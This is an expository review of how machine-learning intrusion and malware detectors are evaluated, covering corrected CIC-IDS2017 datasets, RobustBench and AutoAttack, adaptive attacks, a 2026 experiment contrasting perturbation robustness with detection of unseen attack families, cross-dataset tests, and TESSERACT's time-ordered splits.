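Two teams with some members in common have released corrected versions of CIC-IDS2017, Engelen and colleagues in 2021 and Liu and colleagues in 2022. Liu and colleagues also corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Both teams started again from the raw packets. *CNS2022 Code* (2022) explains how to rebuild the version by Liu and colleagues. For CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the user first deletes a capture file that repeats traffic from the previous day, then repairs damaged files, puts the packets back in order, runs a modified CICFlowMeter and applies new labelling scripts. The scripts are valuable in themselves because, according to fkie-cad's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018*, an entry in a catalogue of security datasets, the dataset's makers never documented their labelling logic transparently.

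These releases correct the flow boundaries, the computed features and many of the labels, but the underlying traffic is still what the institute generated in July 2017. DoS Hulk still closes its connections, the attackers still request the same web page, and all the traffic comes from one small network in a single week. Corrections can also make the test easier, because they remove confusing flows that had lowered scores. Engelen and colleagues obtained the highest scores anyone had reported on the data.

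Adding variety requires new traffic. Flood and colleagues generated web floods for 60 combinations of page size and connection speed and added them to CIC-IDS2017. Similarity within the class fell from 0.98 to 0.89, and the share of near-identical pairs in the worst cluster fell from 0.98 to 0.62. They recommend against drawing training and test attacks from the same class of the same dataset, because a detector is supposed to recognise attacks it was not trained on.

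Researchers still use the corrected releases inconsistently. *Payload-Aware Intrusion Detection with CMAE and Large Language Models* (2025) describes its data as a pre-processed subset of CIC-IDS2017 with missing values removed, but does not call it a corrected release. It classifies packets, so labelling errors affect it more than errors in building flows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which compares detectors on altered and unseen attacks, uses a corrected release. It also removes exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, leaving 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with the 159,023 that Engelen and colleagues counted in their own corrected version.

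## RobustBench and the measurement of resistance to small changes

The intrusion datasets contain attacks only in their original form. Most of what researchers know about measuring resistance to altered attacks comes from image classification. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, is the best-known attempt to standardise the measurement. Testers of security products could copy much of its procedure, but some of its definitions depend on properties of images that network traffic lacks.

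### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that neural networks could misclassify photographs after changes too small for a person to notice.

To measure this weakness, a tester must decide how large a change the attacker may make. RobustBench's main leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes such as deer and trucks. Each pixel consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, a limit written as ε = 8/255 because researchers divide the numbers by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. A pixel with the values (200, 120, 40) can become (208, 112, 48), which to a person is much the same orange-brown, but it can't become (209, 120, 40).

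The attacker may change all 3,072 numbers in a picture at once. The distance from the original is the largest change to any single number, a measure written as ℓ∞, and the pictures within the limit form the ε-ball around the original. *RobustBench* (Croce, Flammarion and colleagues, 2020) took the limit from earlier research, which had chosen it so that the correct label should stay the same throughout the ball.

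Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly everywhere in the ball. Write f for the classifier, x for a picture, y for its correct class and δ for the change:

robust accuracy = share of pictures for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ of size at most ε

An image counts as a failure if the model misclassifies any point in the ball around it. Ordinary (or "clean") accuracy is the same measure with ε = 0, so robust accuracy can never exceed it.

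No one can compute robust accuracy by trying every change, because with whole-number colour values, one ball can hold 17^3,072 pictures, a number with 3,780 digits. Testers instead run an attack, an algorithm that searches the ball for a misclassified point. If the attack finds one, the picture counts as a failure. If it finds none, such a point may still exist. The share of pictures for which the attack finds no misclassified point is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A mathematical proof would give a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues left proofs out of the leaderboard because the bounds they give are often far below the true robust accuracy.

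### AutoAttack

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how a small change in each colour value would affect the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. It then moves every value one step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any value that has left the ball, and repeats:

x ← P(x + η · sign(∇L(x)))

Here η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and P returns the picture to the ball.

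Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons why PGD can make a model look more robust than it is. First, the tester must choose the step size, and a poor choice leaves the search stuck. Second, the usual loss, cross-entropy, becomes almost flat when a model is extremely confident, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. For example, the accuracy of a model by Atzmon and colleagues fell only from 81.3% to 79.7% under a gradient attack with this loss, but other attacks showed that its robust accuracy was at most 40.2%. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant changed none of its decisions, but it restored the gradients and made PGD much more effective.

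Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into a package called AutoAttack:

| Attack | How it searches |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient, halves the step size when progress stalls, and restarts from the best point so far |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | Works the same way with a different loss, aiming at nine wrong classes in turn |
| FAB | Uses gradients to find the smallest change that alters the answer |
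| Square Attack | Makes random changes and observes only the output scores, without gradients |

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio", where logits are the model's raw scores for each class. In its basic form, the loss is:

DLR = −(score of correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 scales the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the loss does not change. Overconfidence therefore cannot flatten this loss.

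AutoAttack counts a picture as a failure if any of its four attacks succeeds. If two attacks each fool a model on 40% of pictures, with no pictures in common, together they fool it on 80%. Combining attacks also guards against one of them failing completely. A model by Pang and colleagues had 89.48% accuracy against the first attack in the table and 0% against the second. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes a face classifier, with a defence meant to keep its training data private, that had 88.8% accuracy against Square Attack alone, 0.9% against APGD, and 0% against all four attacks.

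Fixed attack settings make scores comparable because developers can no longer tune the attack to their own defence, which could make it too weak or too strong for a fair comparison. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components, in one case using a version that needed slightly more computation. They measured lower accuracy under attack than the developers had reported in all but one case, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models.

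AutoAttack also changed the ranking of the models, so the developers' published figures were a poor guide to choosing a defence. Among the models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one by Zhang and Xu had the highest published robust accuracy, 68.7%. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 36.5%, below the 44.0% of a model that Madry and colleagues had published in 2018. A model by Carmon and colleagues came first with 59.5%.

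### Which defences RobustBench excludes

Croce and colleagues require a public paper and a copy of the trained model for each submission, and they run AutoAttack on the model themselves. They also exclude three kinds of defence that tend to obstruct attacks without making the model more robust.

One kind of model has zero gradients, for example because it rounds the input to a few levels. Gradient attacks then fail, and attacks that don't use gradients are usually weaker. Another kind makes random choices while classifying. It may classify the same picture differently each time, so the definition of robust accuracy no longer applies, and the randomness also makes gradients noisy. A third kind solves an optimisation problem for every prediction, such as searching for a cleaned-up version of the picture, which makes gradients very difficult to compute or means they take a lot of computation.

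These rules reflect what a standard attack can measure, and a defence that breaks them may still work. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness. They also accept results from attacks that other researchers design for a particular model, and they publish the lower of the two results, from the standard attack or the tailored one.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Carmon and colleagues' model topped the first leaderboard in 2020, with 59.53% robust accuracy and 89.69% clean accuracy. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% robust accuracy for a network trained on both real and AI-generated images. It gave the leaderboard's best score at the time as 71.07%.

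The highest robust accuracy in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is 75.28%, from a model with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Bunzel took the 98 models for this task from RobustBench, and the newest dates from 2024. The best model uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds an operator to a trained network to block small variations in its internal features. This may also block the gradients that attacks follow, so the score could depend more than usual on the choice of attack.

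*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first. Both models use the same network architecture, so the MeanSparse entry may be a modified version of Bartoldson's, or the 2026 paper may have used an older copy of the leaderboard. Either way, the best model still fails on about a quarter of the pictures when an attacker can change each colour value by 8.

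Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust model misclassifies 6.4% of them, about 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary model. Some of the difference is due to architecture. On average, the 98 models were 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. If adversarial training multiplied an intrusion detector's false positives by 13, analysts might be worse off than with the less robust detector.

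### Adaptive attacks

A defence by Xiao and colleagues shows how far AutoAttack's upper bound on robust accuracy can be from the true value. In each layer of the network, the defence keeps only the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient poorly predicts the output even at nearby points. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%.

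But Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had done better than the three attacks that do. This was suspicious because an attack with more information should not do worse. Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. They then made AutoAttack show a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

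Their rerun was a simple adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. If the developers later change the defence, the attack must account for the change.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no developers tested new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They broke all thirteen defences they chose from leading machine-learning conferences, even though almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks. Many of these developers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

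Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its source code, guessed why the original test might have missed a weakness, and wrote a loss function to target it. Their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Against defences that detect tampered pictures, for example, they could alter the input until its internal features in the network matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, leaving little difference for the detector to find. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training performed worse than adversarial training alone.

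Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen cannot be used to estimate how often defences fail in general. However, they did not choose defences for being easy to break, and they published every result. The developers of all but one defence acknowledged that the attack worked.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. This limits any standard test, including AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein themselves call a minimal test. Like CIC-IDS2017, a fixed attack can help a buyer rule out a security product, but a good result does not show how the product would perform if a skilled person spent a few weeks attacking it.

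### Unreliable attack software

Even a standard attack gives a useful bound only if it is implemented correctly. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original researchers' code. They ran the attacks on nine image classifiers and limited each to 2,000 passes through the model per image, so that slow attacks gained no advantage.

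To score an attack, they plotted the model's robust accuracy against ε. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner and leaves less area under it. They also constructed a best-known attack by taking, for each picture, the smallest successful change that any implementation had found. The score, which they call optimality, is:

optimality = (R − A) / (R − A*)

A is the area under the attack's curve, and A* is the area under the best-known attack's curve. R is the area of a rectangle whose height is the model's clean accuracy and whose width is the ε at which the best-known attack fools the model on every picture. An attack that scores 100% matches the best-known attack, and one that scores 0% never works within that range.

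The same attack could score very differently depending on the library. On CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 97.5% under the ℓ∞ limit, while the version in the ART library scored 77.5%. Under a limit on the sum of all changes (ℓ1), the scores were 90.9% and 26%. By default, ART's version starts from five random points instead of one, which uses up the allowance before the attack can look for smaller changes. The gap is therefore due to default settings as much as bad code, and a larger allowance would probably narrow it.

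The original code was not always better either. On ImageNet, a larger image dataset, it scored 39.1% under the ℓ∞ limit, against 97% for the AdvLib library. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used DLR loss. AutoAttack avoids this problem because it uses both.

Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors, some of which make an attack crash. An attack that runs normally but misses weaknesses is more dangerous than an obvious crash, because it makes the model look more robust than it is. A vendor who tests a product with a weak implementation gets an inflated score, even without intending to deceive. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that certification based on such a test may be invalid. A test report should therefore name the attack, the software version, the settings and the number of passes.

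### From pictures to files and network flows

AttackBench covers only image classifiers, and Croce and colleagues mention malware detection only as a possible extension. The ε-ball is useful for images because a small enough change leaves the meaning intact. Changes to malicious files and traffic must instead preserve function. The program must still run and the password guess must still reach the server, and the distance between the original and the altered version is a poor guide to whether they will.

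An attacker can make very large changes without breaking the attack. Compressing and encrypting a malicious program alters nearly every byte, but the program unpacks itself and runs as before. The attacker guessing passwords could wait 30 seconds before closing each connection, which would make the 1.8-second flow more than ten times as long and take almost no effort.

Conversely, many small changes to flow features correspond to no possible traffic. Suppose a designer scales each feature to run from 0 to 1, with maximums of 1,000 packets and 120 seconds. An ε of 8/255 then lets the number of outgoing packets change by up to 31 and the duration by up to 3.8 seconds. The password guess had 14 packets out and 12 back, so the ball around it includes a flow that has no packets in either direction but still carries 2,900 bytes. It also includes flows with 14.3 packets and flows whose average packet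 size doesn't match their totals. The 30-second wait is well outside the ball.

The size of the ball also depends on the scaling. Every colour value in a picture has the same range, but the range of a flow feature depends on the training data. If the longest flow in that data had 100,000 packets instead of 1,000, the same ε would allow a change of 3,137 packets. Readers can therefore learn little from a vendor's report of robustness "at ε = 8/255" on flow features unless the scaling is public.

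These problems bias the score in opposite directions. Impossible flows make a detector look worse than it is, since an error on traffic that no one can send does no harm. Leaving out large but harmless-looking changes makes the detector look better than it is. An attack on images at least gives an upper bound on a quantity that people care about, but the result on flow features is neither an upper nor a lower bound on resistance to real attackers. A test must count only changes that a real file or sequence of packets could produce.

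A single average is also unsuitable because it hides differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varies widely between classes and is especially low for images of deer. Like plain accuracy, robust accuracy can also mislead when one class dominates the data. About 80% of the flows in CIC-IDS2017 are harmless, so a detector that any attacker could evade might still score 80%. Testers should instead report perturbation robustness separately for each kind of attack, alongside the false-positive rate.

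RobustBench's rules would even exclude some common detectors, such as the random forests used in several of the experiments on CIC-IDS2017. A random forest's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A security benchmark could not simply adopt AutoAttack and would need strong attacks that work without gradients.

The stated purpose of RobustBench is to identify which ideas for training robust models work best. It was not meant to certify products, and Croce and colleagues write that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. For comparing training methods, a simple and somewhat artificial threat model is acceptable as long as it is the same for everyone, and the leaderboard has exposed many inflated claims. This does not justify a vendor presenting an ε-ball score as evidence that a product resists attackers. Such a vendor would do better to copy the procedure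 by giving independent testers the model, letting them run the attacks, and publishing any lower figure found later.

Even as a comparison of training methods, the leaderboard ranks models mainly by one ability, resistance to small changes. Croce and colleagues also checked whether the CIFAR-10 models were less confident about unfamiliar pictures, such as house numbers and textures, which is the closest their study comes to testing detection of unseen attacks. Models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes were generally worse at this than ordinary models. Those trained to resist changes of limited overall size (ℓ2) did about as well as ordinary ones. Training for robustness therefore need not weaken this ability, but greater robustness to small changes did not improve it.

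## A 2026 experiment on perturbed attacks and unseen attacks

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions when it worked well in other fields. They argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter, for instance, learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, and most new spam resembles old spam. An anomaly detector has no examples of attacks to learn from, so it works only if its training data include nearly every kind of ordinary activity. Sommer and Paxson therefore expected machine learning to be more useful for finding variants of known attacks than for finding unknown ones.

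If they are right, a detector could be excellent at catching perturbed attacks and poor at catching unseen ones. Some researchers still use altered copies of old attacks to stand in for "zero-day" attacks, which nobody has seen before, because labelled examples of unknown attacks are scarce. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, a preprint by Abdulhamid Zaro of Hebron University, tests whether this substitute works. Zaro had planned to use it, and had held back some real attack families only to check that the altered attacks behaved like new ones. They did not, and the mismatch became the subject of the paper.

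### How the experiment works

Zaro started from Liu and colleagues' corrected release of CIC-IDS2017. Removing duplicates left 1,715,197 flows, of which 1,432,904 are harmless. The attacks fall into six families: denial of service (DoS), distributed denial of service (DDoS), port scans, password guessing, botnet traffic and web attacks. Heartbleed and infiltration had too few flows to use. Zaro also removed addresses, ports and timestamps, which left 82 features.

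Two of the four detectors, a random forest and XGBoost, use decision trees. XGBoost builds its trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The other two detectors are neural networks: a small convolutional network (CNN) and an FT-Transformer, which applies the attention mechanism of language models to tables of numbers. Zaro trained each detector with five random seeds, which changed the sample of flows and the model's starting state. For every run, Zaro set aside 20,000 harmless flows and placed the alert threshold at the score that 1% of them exceeded.

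The attacker in the experiment may change 42 of the 82 features. These features describe what the attacker's machine sends and when, and include totals that depend on it, such as the flow's duration. The server's replies, the TCP flags and the protocol fields stay fixed. The limit ε applies on a logarithmic scale, so it restricts the ratio between the old and new values. At ε = 0.2, a typical feature can grow by a factor of 1.9, which Zaro considers plausible for a real attacker. At ε = 0.5, it can grow by a factor of 5, which serves as a stress test. A logarithmic limit suits network traffic better than a fixed ε-ball on raw features, but it still rules out some changes that take an attacker almost no effort, such as keeping the connection for a password guess open for 30 seconds.

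The experiment uses six procedures to search for altered flows that escape detection. A random control adds or subtracts ε from each feature without using any model. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step along the gradient of a separate neural network and submits the result to the detector. A transferred version of PGD takes ten smaller steps along the same network's gradient. White-box PGD uses the two neural detectors' own gradients. A search modelled on the SimBA attack changes one feature at a time and keeps each change that lowers the detector's score, so it also works on trees. A tree-aware search takes the values at which the trees split and tries numbers just above and below them.

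To test unseen attacks, Zaro retrained each detector on harmless traffic and five of the six attack families, reset the threshold, and counted alerts on the missing family. Repeating this for every family gives the leave-one-attack-family-out test. The network and features stay the same throughout, so a fall in detection must come from the family's absence in training.

### Altered attacks and unseen families

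All four detectors caught at least 99.9% of the known attacks in their original form. The first column of numbers below gives each detector's lowest detection rate under any of the procedures with ε up to 0.2.

| Detector | Altered known attacks | Unseen families, average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 23.5 |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 59.5 |
| CNN | 90.9% | 25.8% | 65.0 |
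| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 71.8 |

The gap was positive for every detector in every run. The altered attacks are mostly denial of service, while the average for unseen families counts each family equally. Weighting the families equally in both columns still leaves gaps of 23 to 66 points. The neural networks weakened under the stress test. At ε = 0.5, the SimBA-style search cut the CNN's detection rate to 18.7%, while both tree models stayed above 99%.

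The averages for unseen families conceal very large differences.

| Family absent from training | Random forest | XGBoost | CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| DDoS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

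DDoS is the only family that every detector caught, probably because it resembles the ordinary DoS attacks that remained in the training data. Without DDoS, the averages fall to 71%, 28%, 11% and 7%.

The results also depend heavily on the random seed. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans with two seeds and about a quarter with the other three. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. A vendor who ran the test once could honestly report either result. The botnet and web-attack rows are especially uncertain because they come from only 221 and 32 test flows per run, and Zaro draws no conclusions about those two families.

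The robustness score is a poor guide to which detector to buy. It correctly ranks the tree-based models above the neural networks, but the random forest and XGBoost both score 99.7%, although the random forest catches almost twice as many unseen attacks. With only four detectors, the 0.60 correlation between the robustness score and the share of unseen attacks caught could easily be chance.

Other claims about unseen attacks use much weaker definitions. *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) reports 99.07% accuracy on novel attacks, but it labels a point "zero-day" whenever the point's distance reaches a threshold. That figure measures how well the system reproduces a distance rule, not how well it detects new attacks that look ordinary, which should worry buyers most.

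### Other explanations for the gap

Weak attacks could make the trees look more robust than they are, so Zaro wrote the evasion problem for the tree models as a set of equations and inequalities and had a solver search for any successful change within the limits. The solver proved that no such change existed at ε = 0.2 for at least 99.8% of the sampled flows. This surprised Zaro, who suggests that the trees rely on server replies and flags, which the attacker could not change, but has not tested this explanation.

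Many of the altered flows were also impossible. For example, bytes per second should equal total bytes divided by duration. On average, 74% to 93% of altered flows failed checks of eight such relationships. When Zaro recalculated the dependent features after each step, the lowest detection rate at ε up to 0.2 became 93.2%, and the gaps remained between 24 and 70 points.

The main runs split flows at random, which can inflate scores on this dataset. To measure the effect, Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each class and tested them on the latest 30%. The CNN's robustness fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, so the random split had inflated its score. Detection of unseen families also fell, to 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the CNN. The gaps between robustness and detection of unseen families hardly changed.

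Detectors that never learn from attacks might cope better with new ones, so Zaro tried two anomaly detectors trained only on harmless flows. Both missed most attack flows. An isolation forest, which scores a flow by how easily random cuts separate it from the rest, caught 10.5% on average across the families. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct ordinary flows and flags those it reconstructs badly, caught 4.6%. With a 1% threshold, an attack must look stranger than 99% of harmless flows, and harmless traffic includes many unusual flows. These results fit Sommer and Paxson's argument well.

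Reporting only the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless flow, would have hidden the failure. The anomaly detectors reached 0.88 and 0.90. XGBoost scored 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only 10% of them at the threshold.

Zaro also trained the tree models to identify the attack family and to raise an alert when they had low confidence that a flow was harmless. XGBoost's average on unseen families rose from 40.2% to 52.7%, but nearly all of the gain came from the small botnet family, and the random forest's average fell to 67.0%.

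Zaro also tested three detectors with three seeds on the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The gap reappeared, at 16.5 points for the random forest, 28.1 for XGBoost and 67.9 for the CNN. Both tree models caught all of the unseen password guessing in this dataset, whereas XGBoost had caught 4.2% on CIC-IDS2017. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the data. Its direction was the same on both datasets, but the same institute made both, so this result needs confirmation on traffic from other sources.

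### Alerts at a 1% false-positive rate

A 1% false-positive rate would produce about 2,900 false alerts a day even on this small network, which had a few computers and 25 simulated users. The five days of traffic contain 1,432,904 harmless flows, and 1% of them is 14,329. Reviewing a day's false alerts at one minute each would take six analysts a full shift. In the time-ordered test, the same threshold produced false-positive rates of 1.4% to 1.6% on later traffic from the same week, which would mean 4,000 to 4,600 false alerts a day.

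Axelsson's limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow about three false alarms. Raising the threshold enough to meet it could only reduce detection of unseen families, so the figures in the table are upper limits for a detector that meets his standard. It is unknown how much lower the figures would be, because 20,000 harmless flows are too few to set such a strict threshold.

### Limits of the experiment

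The paper is a preprint by one author, who used an AI assistant to write and run the code. Zaro has published the code and the results for each seed so that others can check them. The attacks change features, and although the totals were recalculated, nobody has shown that real packets could produce each altered flow. Six attack families is a small sample, and whether a family counts as new depends on how the experimenter draws its boundaries, as DDoS shows. The neural networks were small and trained for only ten rounds, so larger ones might do better. Zaro did not try adversarial training, which might raise robustness without changing detection of unseen attacks.

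These limits make the exact percentages unreliable as forecasts. They weaken the main conclusion much less, because one clear case is enough to show that a system can score high on robustness and still detect new attacks poorly.

### Conflicting results on altered attacks

The random forest's high robustness is harder to generalise. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 1.2 million flows from a network of internet-connected devices. They altered the flows with FGSM, using a neural network's gradients, and limited each change to 1% of a feature's standard deviation. The random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8%. A model that labelled every flow harmless would have scored about the same, since 26.9% of the test flows are harmless. The neural network's accuracy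 was still 95.5%.

The choice of features is a more likely cause than the sharp thresholds at which trees split, which Raj and colleagues blame. Zaro's trees also have sharp thresholds, yet they withstood an exact search with much larger changes. Raj and colleagues kept the flow's identifier, ports and timestamp among their 30 features, and their attacker could shift all of them. A forest may learn that the port scans took place between two particular times, and a slight change to the timestamp then moves a scan outside that window. Zaro had removed those fields and barred the attacker from changing 40 others. Neither study tested this explanation.

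*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tests fifteen detectors on eight attacks prepared against one neural network, without restricting which features an attacker controls. The detectors' average recall falls from 87% to 67%, and the random forest's falls from 97% to 65%. The lower figures include both altered and ordinary attacks. On altered attacks alone, the random forest's detection rate works out to roughly 30%.

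| Study | What the attacker may change | Random forest, original | Random forest, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaro | 42 of 82 features | 100% detection | 99.7% detection |
| Raj and colleagues | All 30, including the time and flow identifier | 99.98% accuracy | 26.8% accuracy |
| Alatawi | Flow features without a stated restriction | 97% detection | about 30% detection |

The datasets and attacks also differ, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the attacker's freedom. It does show that calling random forests robust or fragile is meaningless without a threat model.

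Alatawi proposes to combine the results into one Robustness Index:

RI = (balanced accuracy + macro-F1 − attack success rate + 1) / 3

Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers in each class, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes. The fifteen detectors average 0.68 on the index. A device that raised an alert on every flow would score about 0.58 on the same data, because it would never miss an altered attack. The index is unsuitable for buyers because such a useless device scores so close to the average detector. The index also leaves out unseen attacks.

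Alatawi's best defence scores 0.98 after training on attacks altered by the same eight methods used in the test. It may have learned to recognise the changes those methods make to a flow, so the score is weak evidence of how well it would handle attacks altered by other methods.

Results by type of attack also depend on whether the tester measures detection of slightly changed attacks or of attacks missing from the training data. Raj and colleagues found that small changes affected detection of reconnaissance, such as port scanning, the most and password guessing the least. In Zaro's experiment, three of the four detectors missed more than 95% of password guessing when they had not trained on it. Evidently, recognizing a known attack despite small changes gives detectors little protection when that attack is missing from their training data.

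### Detectors on another network

A cross-dataset test trains a detector on one network's traffic and tests it on another's. It is closer to what happens when a company installs a product, but the results are harder to interpret because the harmless traffic, the attacks and the recording tools all change at once.

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, trained models on UNSW-NB15 and tested them on ToN-IoT, then did the reverse. A random forest's accuracy was 95% and 99.8% when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, but fell to 38% and 40% when it was tested on the other one. Some of the drop may come from missing features, because the cross-dataset tests used only the seven features the datasets share, while the same-dataset tests used each dataset's full set.

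After the move to ToN-IoT, one of their models, logistic regression, had 78% accuracy, 78% precision and 99.8% recall. These figures imply that attacks made up about 78% of the data and that the model flagged nearly every harmless flow, so labeling every flow an attack would have worked equally well.

*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) reports a similar collapse in four small models meant for industrial equipment. The models' F1 was 0.97 on the original network, between 0.18 and 0.28 on a second, and between 0.09 and 0.13 on a third. On the third network, a decision tree still detected 97.6% of attacks, but its accuracy implies that it also flagged about 99% of harmless traffic. The tree relied most on flows with no destination port, which made up 40.5% of attack traffic in the training data but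 less than 0.5% on either of the other networks.

The two kinds of test reveal different failures. In Zaro's experiment, the detectors raised no alerts when a new attack arrived on a familiar network, but on an unfamiliar network several of them raised alerts on almost everything. A buyer who looked only at the detection rate would notice the first failure but mistake the second for good performance.

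Hakim and colleagues also report that the third network looked easier than the second in a test with balanced classes, but harder in one with the natural mix. This reversal is less interesting than it seems because, judging by their figures, the "balanced" samples contained about 37% attacks for the third network and only 10% for the second. A higher share of attacks raises F1 by itself.

These results are consistent with Zaro's conclusion that robustness and performance on other networks are separate abilities. The two models that performed best on the second network were the least robust, falling to 6% accuracy under attack. The evidence is weak because it comes from one run on 100 flows, and because all sixteen features are binary, so an attacker cannot change them by small amounts.

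*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model that received each flow as text, and found that the better model depended on the test. The two tied on the original network. XGBoost scored 15 F1 points higher on another network, where RoBERTa's false-positive rate reached 78%, but RoBERTa did better against altered attacks by about 17 points.

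Their experiment with features shows that the F1 score on the original network is a poor predictor of the score on another. Removing two time-to-live features left an F1 of 0.997 on the original network and 0.05 on the other. Removing seven more left the first score at 0.997 but raised the second to 0.81. Atif and Ali chose the final set of features by its score on the other network, so 0.81 probably overestimates the score on a third, unseen network.

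Training on some local traffic can help, but not always. When Hakim and colleagues added 14,805 labelled flows from the second network, the decision tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64. A recurrent network reached 0.59 with 2,961 flows and then got worse with more, while the convolutional network did not improve. A buyer would also need someone who already knows which flows are attacks to label them.

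## TESSERACT and the testing of malware classifiers over time

Even a detector that stays on the network where it was trained meets unfamiliar data, because harmless software and attacks both change. Zaro's time-ordered test covered only five days of traffic, but malware researchers can test over much longer periods because public archives hold millions of dated files. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) used one of these archives to test Android malware classifiers over two years, and the scores fell far below the published ones.

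### How a random split leaks the future

A malware classifier gives weight to whatever separated malicious from harmless files in its training data. DREBIN, one of the classifiers in the TESSERACT study, turns each app into a long list of ones and zeros. Each entry records whether the app has a certain permission, contains a certain web address or calls a certain system function. Training gives every entry a weight, and DREBIN classifies a new app by adding up the weights of the entries that are present:

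score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 or 0, and a positive score means malware.

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Suppose a family appears in June 2016 and its 200 variants all contact the same new server. Researchers who shuffle three years of apps and hold back a tenth for testing will put about 180 variants in the training data and 20 in the test data. The classifier gives the server's address a large weight and catches all 20. A classifier that a company installed in May 2016 would have no weight for that address and might miss the whole family.

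Ten-fold cross-validation, which is common in malware research, has the same fault. Researchers divide the data into ten parts at random and test on each part after training on the other nine, so almost every family is in the training data.

### The data and the three constraints

Pendlebury and colleagues took 129,728 apps dated January 2014 to December 2016 from the AndroZoo archive. They labelled the apps with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. An app counted as harmless if no product flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They left out apps with one to three detections, about 13% of the archive, which probably made the test easier. They trained on the apps from 2014 and tested on each month of 2015 and 2016.

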